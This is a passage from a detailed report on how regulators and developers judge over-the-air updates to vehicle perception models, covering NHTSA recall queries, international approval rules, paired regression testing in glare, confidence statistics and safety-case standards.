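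Twenty crashes alone do not show that the remedy failed, because two million cars cover a great distance in four months. NHTSA's own test is more direct evidence. Its engineers covered a camera, probably the cabin camera that watches the driver, and could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. In cars already on the road, drivers also had to turn on the single-pull option themselves, and they could turn it off again. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also notes that Tesla had released other relevant updates outside the recall, and the agency wanted to know why.

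The agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, listed separately for cars with and without the remedy. With those figures, it could compare crash rates, although owners who install updates late may also drive differently. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes individual parts of the remedy would prevent and, if so, how.

Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 cars by the end of 2025, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts the cars that have the software. It doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention, though it would be an excellent result for a recall that required a workshop visit. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result from the query it opened more than two and a half years earlier.

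The school-bus update led to a similar query. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that same November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The number of incidents per bus encountered may still have fallen, because the period after the update covers almost a year and Waymo's fleet was growing.

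### Which updates need approval first?

In many countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. An authority reviews the documents and has a sample vehicle tested. Countries that have joined a 1958 UN agreement, including EU members, Britain and Japan, accept each other's approvals under UN regulations that they both apply. The United States and China have not joined the agreement.

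The table compares the rules for later changes. Every row except the US one is an outline, and national authorities can ask for more.

| Rules | What needs approval before release | What the authority receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recall law | Nothing | A recall report, and answers to any questions from NHTSA | The recall report and parts of investigation files |
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | An update that affects an approved system | Access to the manufacturer's update process and records | Very little |
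| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | A change that could affect the system's compliance | Safety documents, test results and reports from use | The approval, but seldom the evidence |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, automated driving | A change that calls for new tests or a new certificate | Safety documents, test results and reports from use | The approval, but seldom the evidence |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | A change that could affect the system's compliance | A safety case, test results and reports from use | Probably little beyond the approval |
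| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Depends on detailed rules and the terms of each authorisation | Evidence that the car can drive itself safely and legally | Government reports on overall performance |
| China's 2025 notice on over-the-air updates | Changes to approved technical parameters, and automated driving functions | A filing before every over-the-air update | Recall notices, but not the full filings |

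Regulation 156 is the most relevant to routine updates, and it leaves the first decision to the manufacturer. An authority audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the systems it affects, and confirmation that it passed the manufacturer's own checks. An identification number shows which version of the approved software a car is running.

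Suppose a carmaker retrains its perception model on images of glare, and the same model controls automatic emergency braking. If the carmaker concludes that the change does not affect the approval for braking, it records its reasons, which an auditor may see later, and releases the update. If the change does affect the approval, the carmaker must go back to the authority, which can ask for new tests. But the UN's standard braking tests, like the American ones, exclude driving towards a low sun, so an updated model that did worse in glare could be released by either route.

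Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised). The Dutch vehicle authority approved that system in April 2026, and as of early September, an EU-wide vote on it was expected in October. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. The authority may have examined far more evidence than NHTSA sees before a US release, but outsiders cannot judge how well the system performed in glare or darkness. Secrecy is also a problem in the United States, as Tesla's redacted crash reports show.

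The EU adopted its own rules for automated driving systems in 2022, which at first limited each type to 1,500 vehicles per year. Under general EU law, a manufacturer must tell the authority about changes to the approved design. If the documents change but no test needs repeating, the authority issues a "revision". If it needs new tests or has to change the certificate, it issues an "extension". A large enough change requires a new approval. An updated perception model might fall into any of these groups, depending on how much the authority thinks it alters the car's behaviour.

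The UN adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. Regulation 185 is for countries with type approval, according to UNECE (2026), the UN commission that manages both sets. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), this second set requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Sidley explains that there is no single performance figure a system must reach. The main question for an update is therefore whether the safety case still holds. This approach is more flexible than a fixed test and can cover low sun, but the answer depends more on the reviewer's skill.

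Connected Automated Driving lists the United States among the supporters and gives late July 2026 as the date of entry into force. That date may not apply to Regulation 185, since new regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take effect at least six months after formal notification. A vote for the Global Technical Regulation commits the United States to consider adopting it domestically, but not to adopt it. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed both sets of rules but called them a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

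Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will make a company legally responsible for how its authorised cars drive. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and a company that hides safety information or gives false information may be committing a crime. The act does not list which updates need a new authorisation decision. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so it has not yet been tested on a retrained perception model.

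China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened their rules in February 2025. A manufacturer must file an over-the-air update with the ministry before releasing it. Filing is enough for minor changes, but if an update changes approved technical parameters, the manufacturer must first get the approval amended, and automated driving functions need the ministry's permission. A manufacturer that uses an update to correct a safety defect must also carry out a recall, and it may not use updates to conceal defects. As written, these rules make it harder to release a safety fix quietly than the American system does.

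### Faster repairs or earlier checks?

The best argument for fast release is that people remain exposed to a known danger until the software is fixed. Zoox had its update on the road in 25 days. A review lasting several months would have left the old software in use or kept the cars parked. Reviews also discourage small improvements if each one requires months of paperwork, and companies may then combine them into a few large updates that are harder to check.

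The best argument for checking an over-the-air update before release is that it can spread a regression through a whole fleet before anyone notices. Crashes are rare, so evidence of a mistake may take months to appear. Other road users never agreed to take part in the trial. The company also has an interest in believing that its fix works. Waymo was confident about its school-bus update, but more incidents followed within weeks.

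A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a good update would prevent *b* crashes a week and a review delays it by *T* weeks. Suppose also that the update has a probability *p* of containing a serious regression, that the review would catch it with probability *c*, and that it would otherwise cause *h* extra crashes a week for *d* weeks. The review prevents more crashes than it costs when

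*p* × *c* × *h* × *d* > *b* × *T*

In an invented example, an update would prevent one crash every two weeks, so delaying it for an eight-week review allows four crashes. If the update has a 5% chance of containing a serious regression that would cause two extra crashes a week for ten weeks, and the review has a 50% chance of catching it, the review prevents half a crash on average. If those chances are 20% and 80%, and the regression would cause five extra crashes a week over the same period, the review prevents an average of eight. No published data would allow a regulator to replace these figures with real ones for a perception model.

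The value of *c* may be the weakest point of prior approval. A reviewer who repeats the standard tests in good light has almost no chance of catching a regression in glare. Delaying the fix for review then brings little benefit, however carefully the reviewer works.

Restricting a robotaxi's operating conditions makes it less dangerous to wait for the review of an update. If the car stays off freeways, or out of low sun, until the review is over, the old software causes few of the crashes the update would prevent. The delay then mostly means lost trips.

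A manufacturer that has tested its update could publish the results without delaying the update, by adding a short table to its recall report. The table would give the number of scenes, misses and false alarms for the old and new software. NHTSA already requests much of this information when it investigates, and Zoox could have filed such a table on July 16, the day after its update went out.

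## Which tests can show that an updated model is better and no worse elsewhere?

The best evidence comes from running the previous and updated models on the same scenes, none of them used in training, in both ordinary light and glare. A recall report that listed misses and false alarms would still need a description of the scenes the company had tested. Counting crashes is much less useful for judging a single update, because crashes in difficult light are rare and the software changes often.

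### Why replaying the crash proves little

After a crash, engineers can run the updated model on the recording. If it still misses the obstacle, the update has not fixed the problem. Detecting the obstacle is weak evidence that the update works, because the engineers may have trained the model on that recording or very similar ones, and it may only have learned to recognise that street.

The updated model can also pass by only a small margin. If the threshold is 0.4 and the pedestrian's score rises from 0.39 to 0.41, the model passes, but a slightly different sun angle might reverse the result. One recording can't show how often that would happen.

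### Scenes the model has never seen

A held-out scene is one that developers keep out of training and save for testing. They need to hold out whole drives rather than single frames. At 36 frames per second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so splitting frames at random would put near-copies of the training images into the test. Two drives along the same street on consecutive evenings can also be very similar, so it is safer to hold out whole places too. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about images, takes a similar precaution by using held-out clusters of images to set its threshold.

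A test set also becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 models that each miss 3% of obstacles, and test them all on 2,000 encounters. Each should miss about 60, but some will miss fewer by chance. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would miss only about 46 on average, although it is no better than the others. Developers can avoid this bias by keeping a second held-out set and using it only once, on the model they have chosen.

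Testers should group the scenes by light, object and distance, because an average over all scenes can hide poor performance in one group. Five kinds of hard lighting, four kinds of object and three ranges of distance make 60 groups. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example of an even narrower group: dry urban driving by day, at a junction with traffic signals, at 10–15 metres per second, with software version 5.2. Narrower groups make a weakness easier to locate, but each contains fewer scenes.

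### Negative flips

When an updated model gets a case wrong that the old model got right, researchers call that regression a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied negative flips in image classification in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), and argued that reducing them can matter as much in practice as reducing the overall error. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested. This definition would be one clear answer to NHTSA's question about what Tesla means by "regressions".

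*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, occur because training reduces the average error without protecting any particular case. It also describes a less visible regression, in which the new model still gets the case right but is more easily fooled by a small, deliberate change to the input. Ordinary changes in light could expose a similar weakness, even though they are not deliberate. Testers can look for it by varying the brightness and contrast of scenes that both models get right.

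Adding categories can also cause regressions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) finds that more categories leave less room between neighbouring ones, so a small shift can make even a confident, correct answer wrong. If developers added electric scooters as a separate category, for example, they would need to check that the perception model still recognised pedestrians and cyclists.

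*MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language models, gives a reason to run regression tests even when an update looks minor. It found that updates that improved performance less had more negative flips. The highest rates were above 60%, though on tasks with a continuous score, such as writing summaries, even slight changes can count as flips. These rates may not carry over to driving.

Developers can reduce negative flips, the cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, during training. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, trains the new model to agree with the old one and gives extra weight to the cases the old one got right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* reports that other researchers set a maximum negative flip rate and look for the best model within that limit. For a car, a developer could set a stricter limit for pedestrians at short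 range than for distant parked cars. The limit applies only to the scenes used to enforce it, so the updated model still needs testing on other scenes.

### A paired comparison in glare

Suppose a developer tests both models on 2,000 held-out encounters in glare. An encounter is one approach to one real obstacle. The previous model misses 60 and the updated model misses 35, including 25 that both miss:

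| | Updated model detects | Updated model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model detects | 1,930 | 10 |
| Previous model misses | 35 | 25 |

The miss rate falls from 3% to 1.75%. The update fixes 35 misses but introduces 10 new ones, so its negative flip rate is 0.5%. A developer that reported only the two miss rates would leave out the 10 regressions.

McNemar's test checks whether the improvement could be luck. It ignores the 1,955 encounters in which the models agree, because these do not show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 45 encounters would be as likely to be a repair as a new miss. With *b* repairs and *c* new misses, the test calculates

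χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (35 − 10)² / 45 = 13.9

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. An exact calculation shows that a split at least as uneven as 35 to 10, in either direction, would occur about once in 4,000 tests of equally good models. If the developer had tested each model on a separate set of 2,000 encounters and got the same miss rates, the evidence would be weaker, because a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 100 tests. Pairing helps because both models are tested on the same easy and hard scenes.

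The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent. If all 35 repairs came from one street on one evening, they would be closer to one success than to 35 as evidence.

The developer also needs to run both models on empty road, because a test that contains only real obstacles cannot show whether the 35 repairs came with more false alarms.

### Are the ten new misses worse than the 35 repairs?

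McNemar's test counts every miss equally, but the update would do more harm than good if the new misses were on average more than 3.5 times as harmful as the repaired ones.

To estimate the harm, engineers can calculate what the car would have done after each late detection. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 0.7 g, a car needs 21 metres to stop. If the updated model first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres, the car hits them at about 33 km/h. If the previous model reported a parked car at 40 metres instead of 60, the self-driving car could still stop comfortably. Fixing 35 delays like that would not make up for 10 collisions with pedestrians.

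The new misses may also fall mainly in one group. Suppose eight of the ten involve cyclists, and none of the 35 repairs do. A split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of tests, so the updated model could be better in glare overall but worse at detecting cyclists in glare. However, a developer that checks 12 groups has up to a 9% chance of finding at least one such split by luck. The sensible response is to collect more scenes with cyclists before release, rather than dismiss the result or treat it as proven.

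Ordinary light matters even more because most driving happens in it. Suppose glare makes up 2% of driving and encounters are spread evenly. Out of 100,000 encounters, 2,000 are then in glare, where the update prevents a net 25 misses. Just 25 extra misses among the other 98,000 encounters would cancel that gain. A test in ordinary light therefore has to be large enough to rule out a regression as small as one extra miss in about 3,900 encounters.

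### Replaying ordinary drives

Replaying recorded drives through both models is the cheapest way to test many scenes. Replay suits perception models because the old and new versions receive the same images. It can cover millions of ordinary scenes, and engineers can repeat it for each candidate model.

Testers also need to know which obstacles were there, and a person looking at the frame may miss the same pedestrian as the model. Salako and Muhammad describe a way to judge the decisions of safety monitors, the software that decides whether to override a planned movement, using what the car recorded later. Similarly, a pedestrian hidden by glare at 60 metres may be obvious at 15, and engineers can then trace the pedestrian's position back to the earlier frames. This fails if the obstacle never becomes visible to the camera, so lidar recordings are useful even for testing a camera-only car.

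Replaying recordings cannot directly show what happens after the updated model changes the car's behaviour. If the recorded car drove on but the updated model would have made it brake, the later images no longer show what the car would have seen. A safe outcome after braking also does not show that the braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, including how other road users might have reacted, and Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the simulation.

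The records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad's example log contains 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would not know how many obstacles the system had missed. Salako and Muhammad show mathematically that such coarse records can lead even a cautious assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They recommend recording the software version and conditions with each decision, which would also let a developer compare models in glare.

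### Simulated glare

In simulation, engineers can place a child behind a parked car at sunset and change the sun's angle one degree at a time, with no risk to anyone. They can also test rare conditions far more often than they occur. If half of the simulated drives have glare but only 2% of real ones do, engineers can calculate the overall miss rate by weighting each result by how common its conditions are in real driving.

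By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on roads, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). But simulated miles are evidence of how a perception model handles glare only if the simulator reproduces the effect of glare on a camera. Many simulations give the planner a ready-made list of objects, so they test its driving decisions but not the perception model.

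Engineers can validate simulated glare by filming a real scene with the sun in a known position and rebuilding it in the simulator. They can then compare the real and simulated images by how much of each is saturated, how bright the stray light is at different angles from the sun, and how noisy the shadows are. *ISETHDR* made a similar comparison for night scenes, using phone photographs at several exposures.

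A perception model may respond to differences between real and simulated images that people do not notice, so engineers should run the same model on both versions of each scene as well as compare the images. Suppose the model misses obstacles in 20 of 200 real scenes and in 20 of their simulated copies, but only five scenes are on both lists. The miss rates match, but a miss in simulation is a poor predictor of a miss in the matching real scene.

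They need to repeat this check with the updated model. If developers trained it on images from the same simulator, it may have learned to handle simulated glare better than real glare. The simulation would then exaggerate the improvement, even if it had predicted the previous model's misses well.

### Track tests

A track test uses real sunlight, a real windscreen and a real camera, and it shows whether the car brakes. Testers can still make a paired comparison by running both models on the same approach to an obstacle, with only one controlling the car. They can then repeat the approach with the other model in control.

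Low sun limits the number of test runs each evening. If it lasts nearly an hour and a half before sunset, a team that starts a run every five minutes could complete about 18, so 300 runs would take about 17 clear evenings. The sun would also move between runs, so testers would need to record its angle each time and alternate between the current and updated models.

Track tests are good for confirming a suspected failure and measuring how late the car brakes, but they are poor at finding unexpected regressions because testers choose the dummy, its clothes and its path in advance. Even if the car stops for the same dummy 300 times, that is very little evidence of how it would respond to a cyclist beside a wet hedge.

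### Silent running

Developers can also run the updated model in customers' cars without letting it control them, a method often called shadow mode. The previous model continues to drive or assist while the updated one processes the same images, and the car records where the two disagree. This tests the updated model on real streets, with dirty lenses and types of glare that the test team did not think of.

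Silent running fits McNemar's test well because only disagreements between the models affect the result. In the glare example, reviewers would need to examine only the 45 real obstacles on which the models disagreed, plus any disagreements caused by false alarms. But silent running would not flag the 25 obstacles that both models missed, so it would reveal only 10 of the updated model's 35 misses. A developer could therefore learn which model was better but not how good either was. Lidar, hard braking by the driver or a random sample of drives could help find the shared misses.

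The car's computer must have enough spare capacity to run the updated model silently alongside the current one, which may be difficult on older hardware. This test also cannot show how drivers respond to new warnings, or whether the updated model would brake so often that they stop using the system.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the updated model controls a small part of the fleet first, and the developer expands the release if nothing goes wrong. This is the first test that shows how the update affects ordinary traffic and drivers, but it also exposes people to any mistakes the model makes.

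A first stage without crashes can be weak evidence that an update is safe. Suppose 10,000 cars receive the update and each drives 10,000 miles a year. In a four-week first stage, they cover about 7.7 million miles, including about 154,000 in glare if glare makes up 2% of driving. If the update doubles the crash rate in glare from one per million miles to two, the expected number of crashes in glare is only about 0.3, and the chance of seeing none is about 73%.

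Near misses and hard braking are more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner. Safety researchers call such measures leading indicators. It is hard to show that they predict crashes, because an update that brakes less may produce fewer hard-braking events and more collisions.

### How much can zero misses prove?

When a test finds no misses at all, the true miss rate could still be above zero. If the model misses a share *p* of obstacles, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, it is

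*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model misses no obstacles in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3 / *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero misses in 300 track runs gives an upper limit of about 1%, and zero in 2,000 encounters gives 0.15%. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7 / *n*, and two raise it to about 6.3 / *n*.

The rule also applies to regressions. In the earlier example, one new miss in every 3,900 ordinary encounters would cancel the benefit in glare. To rule out a rate that high, the developer would need to test about 12,000 ordinary encounters and find no new misses. Finding none in only 2,000 would still be compatible with up to 147 new misses among the 98,000 ordinary encounters, nearly six times the number needed to cancel the benefit.

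Encounters from the same drive share the same weather, camera and streets, so they count for less than independent ones. If a drive supplies *m* encounters whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If 2,000 encounters come from 40 drives of 50 each, and encounters within a drive have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 340 independent encounters. Zero misses would then give an upper limit on the miss rate of about 0.9%, instead of the 0.15% for 2,000 independent encounters. Adding drives would lower this limit much more than adding encounters from the same drives.

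### The mileage problem

The same mathematics explains why developers cannot rely on test driving without a death to prove that their cars are safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate) to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

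If 2% of driving happens in glare, a fleet would need to drive 13.75 billion miles to cover 275 million in glare. The 2% is illustrative, and so is basing the 275 million miles on the average death rate. If human drivers die twice as often per mile in glare, showing that the car matches them would take half the distance. Either way, the developer would probably have replaced the model many times before finishing the test.

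In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones objects to RAND's assumption of a 100-car fleet. One of RAND's longest estimates is that such a fleet would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, the distance needed to measure the death rate fairly precisely. Jones calls this "silly" because 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would take 14 years. His criticism of the number of years is fair, but a larger fleet would still have to drive the same number of miles. Even his fleet would need 22 years to reach 13.75 billion miles, and a larger fleet would expose more people to an unproven model.

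Lorenzo Strigini, the reliability researcher Jones was answering, defends the RAND reasoning but agrees that its assumption that the car and its conditions stay the same is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because it shows how little evidence some companies have for their safety claims, even under ideal conditions.

### Confidence before the first mile

Bayesian methods can greatly reduce the mileage needed by including what a developer knows before road testing begins, which RAND's calculation leaves out. An assessor first states how confident they are in the system, based on its design and earlier tests, and then updates that confidence as the cars drive. In an analysis by Zhao and colleagues, 69 million miles without a death could replace the 275 million, but only if the assessor was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target.

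*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) traces the need for other evidence to a 1990s debate about civil aviation, where affordable test flights could not demonstrate the required safety levels.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how much longer the fleet can operate, after a period without a mishap, before the risk becomes too high. This more modest question suits a staged release. They call the further period the confidence horizon.

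In the simplest version of their method, the assessor has a prior confidence *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, let *x* be the chance that it would have stayed hidden during the driving so far. The probability of no mishap over a further period *k* times as long is then

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*k*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

The assessor does not know *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest probability of no mishap. With *P* = 90% and *k* = 5, that value is about 0.7, meaning that a fault would have a 70% chance of staying hidden so far but only a 17% chance of staying hidden over the next period. The probability of no mishap is then 94%.

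The table shows how much prior confidence an assessor needs:

| Future driving compared with past driving | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Past driving provides much of an assessor's confidence about short periods of future driving, but it barely changes their initial confidence about very long ones.

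Cars that receive an over-the-air update can quickly exceed the confidence horizon, which is the amount of further driving an assessor can be confident will be free of mishaps. Suppose 10,000 cars drive with an updated model for 30 days without a mishap, which makes 300,000 car-days. With 92% prior confidence, the assessor can be 95% confident of no mishap for another 1.5 million car-days. If the developer then expands the release, 50,000 cars would drive that much in 30 days, and a million cars would do so in a day and a half.

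Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that a complex perception model is unlikely to be free of dangerous faults. They therefore extend the method to systems whose mishap rate is probably very low but not zero. This extension works for an early period of limited driving. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million kilometres. One car drives safely for a month, which justifies running three cars the next month and nine the month after. The approximation holds for roughly the first 100 car-months.

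A single mishap destroys the confidence built up by the method, which provides no way to calculate how much driving would restore it. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early testing, when a serious accident would be a strong warning. But this limitation makes the method unsuitable for a large fleet, which will have some accidents even if the cars are acceptably safe.

### Does the previous model's record count?

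The confidence horizon assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, so a model update breaks this assumption. Bishop and colleagues say that the old record can still count in full if the developer convincingly shows that the change does not reduce safety. The tests of the updated model are meant to show this, so the previous model's record cannot replace them. Bishop and colleagues also warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may not reduce the failure rate, and could make it rise and fall without lasting improvement.

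A developer could instead claim partial credit for earlier safe driving. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a car's safe driving in autumn and winter reveals about its safety in spring and summer. The paper assumes 90% confidence that spring and summer are no more dangerous, because 9% of their scenarios are difficult, compared with 14% in autumn and winter. It also assumes 80% confidence, for each period, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000.

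The assessor wants to show that the failure rate in the new season is below one in 1,000. After 200 new scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this without using results from the old season. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises confidence to about 89.9%, which is about as much as 120 more failure-free new scenarios would. Further old scenarios add less and less.

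By this estimate, old evidence keeps about an eighth of its value, but that may be too much for a retrained model, because only the season changes in the example. The paper leaves software updates to future work, though earlier studies have examined some cases in which a new version is probably better than the old one. An assessor can compare weather records to judge whether summer is easier than winter, but retraining can change a model's response to any scene. The weight given to old evidence should therefore depend on the paired tests. If those tests found eight new misses of cyclists, the previous model's good record with cyclists would deserve little weight.

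Past driving also has to resemble the future driving it is used to predict. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. A fleet updated in June might drive for months before it met much low sun during the evening rush hour, so a safe summer would be little evidence that the update had fixed the failure it was meant to fix.

*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on testing autonomous systems, objects more broadly to using an initial period of safe driving to justify more driving, because this exposes other road users to undue risk. It says phased releases of updates have the same problem. The objection is strongest when a developer has little evidence apart from the first few weeks of driving. A careful paired test reduces the risk but does not remove it. The talk suggests building confidence step by step in the safety case instead of relying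 on accumulated mileage.

### What operators publish

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any operator. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to RAND's 275 million. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. It says the mileage is still too small for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it does not report them separately.

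IIHS's independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish how far their cars drive without a human driver.

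Neither source shows how well Waymo's cars perform in glare or darkness. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust its comparison for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers is only an annual average. Researchers can download a list of Waymo's crashes and match them to federal reports, which may help them work out the light at the time of each crash. But the mileage files Waymo describes are divided by location, not by light, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate in low sun.

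Waymo also combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the statistics less precise, and that studies of other safety technologies often combine several manufacturers' systems. This is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but the average could be good even if one version was worse than the one before it.

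Even a full breakdown would not show whether a single update is better. Waymo's figures imply about 180 crashes with injuries over the 271.3 million miles. If 2% of them happened in glare, there would be about four, spread over several years and many software versions. Waymo says it evaluates each new version against acceptance criteria before the version carries passengers without a driver. It does not rely on these crash figures to approve a release.

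## What must a safety case for an updated perception model argue?

Before a developer releases an updated model, even one with good test results, someone has to judge whether the tests covered the right risks, whether the rest of the car works with the new model, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case sets out that judgement step by step so that other people can check it. For an update meant to fix missed obstacles in glare, the case has to support six claims, and a sound objection to any of them is a reason to delay or restrict the release.

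### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as the claim that a robotaxi with the updated model is acceptably safe on one city's streets. Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the authors divide it into narrower sub-claims until they have evidence that bears directly on each one. They also explain why the sub-claims together establish the top claim, and they list their assumptions.

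Suppose one sub-claim is that the updated model detects pedestrians in low sun early enough for the car to stop. The evidence is a test on 2,000 held-out encounters, and the reasoning is that the glare in them resembles what the fleet will meet. One assumption is that every car has the same camera and windscreen as the test cars. If a supplier later changes the windscreen's coating, the result is still correct for the test cars but may no longer support the sub-claim.

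Safety case writers often draw the argument as a diagram. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) warns that such diagrams give little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that companies sometimes draw them to document decisions they have already made. Chen and colleagues, who work at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, build on a newer method called Assurance 2.0. It adds defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. The new windscreen coating would be one. Safety case writers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

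### What each standard adds

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes four of the five documents that shape safety cases for cars, and the American standards body UL publishes the fifth.

| Document | Edition | Subject | Example in glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | The image sensor fails |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm without a fault | A working camera and model miss a pedestrian |
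| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Machine learning | The training data contains too little low sun |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The whole safety case for driving without human supervision | The case ignores dirty lenses that worsen glare |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | The whole automated driving system, at Levels 3 and 4 | The car has no safe response when glare blinds it |

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the five, and a third edition is being drafted. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was still a working draft in March 2026, and the consultancy Omnex (2026) expects publication in the second quarter of 2028.

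Most misses in glare fall under ISO 21448, because nothing in the car has broken. They are the "functional insufficiencies" that NHTSA's administrator wrote about. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers apply the standard. Engineers look for conditions, such as low sun, that could make a working system dangerous. They then test the known dangerous scenes and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and start again.

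ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim, with a focus on machine learning. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must either address or give reasons for leaving out. None of the five documents sets a required rate for detecting obstacles in glare, so a developer that follows all of them must still justify the rate it chooses.

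### The AMLAS method

A team at the University of York wrote the best-known guide to building a safety case for a trained model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the car's safety requirements depend on the model.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements for the model.
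3. Collect suitable data and check it.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it independently, on data the developers have not used.
6. Install it in the car and test the whole system.

Each stage produces part of the argument and evidence for it. Developers must repeat the sixth stage for every update. They must also keep a log of the errors they expect the model to make, so that other parts of the car can allow for them.

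In one of the guide's examples, a pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this in every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If five frames each had an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But glare can hide a pedestrian for many frames in a row, and then all five may be wrong. In another example, the developers assume that the car will drive only in daylight, and the car hands control to a person when the light level drops too low. That check would not detect glare from a low sun, because the light level would still be high.

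Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and for focusing more on development than on what happens in use. AMLAS was also written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, as some planners do.

### SMIRK, a published example

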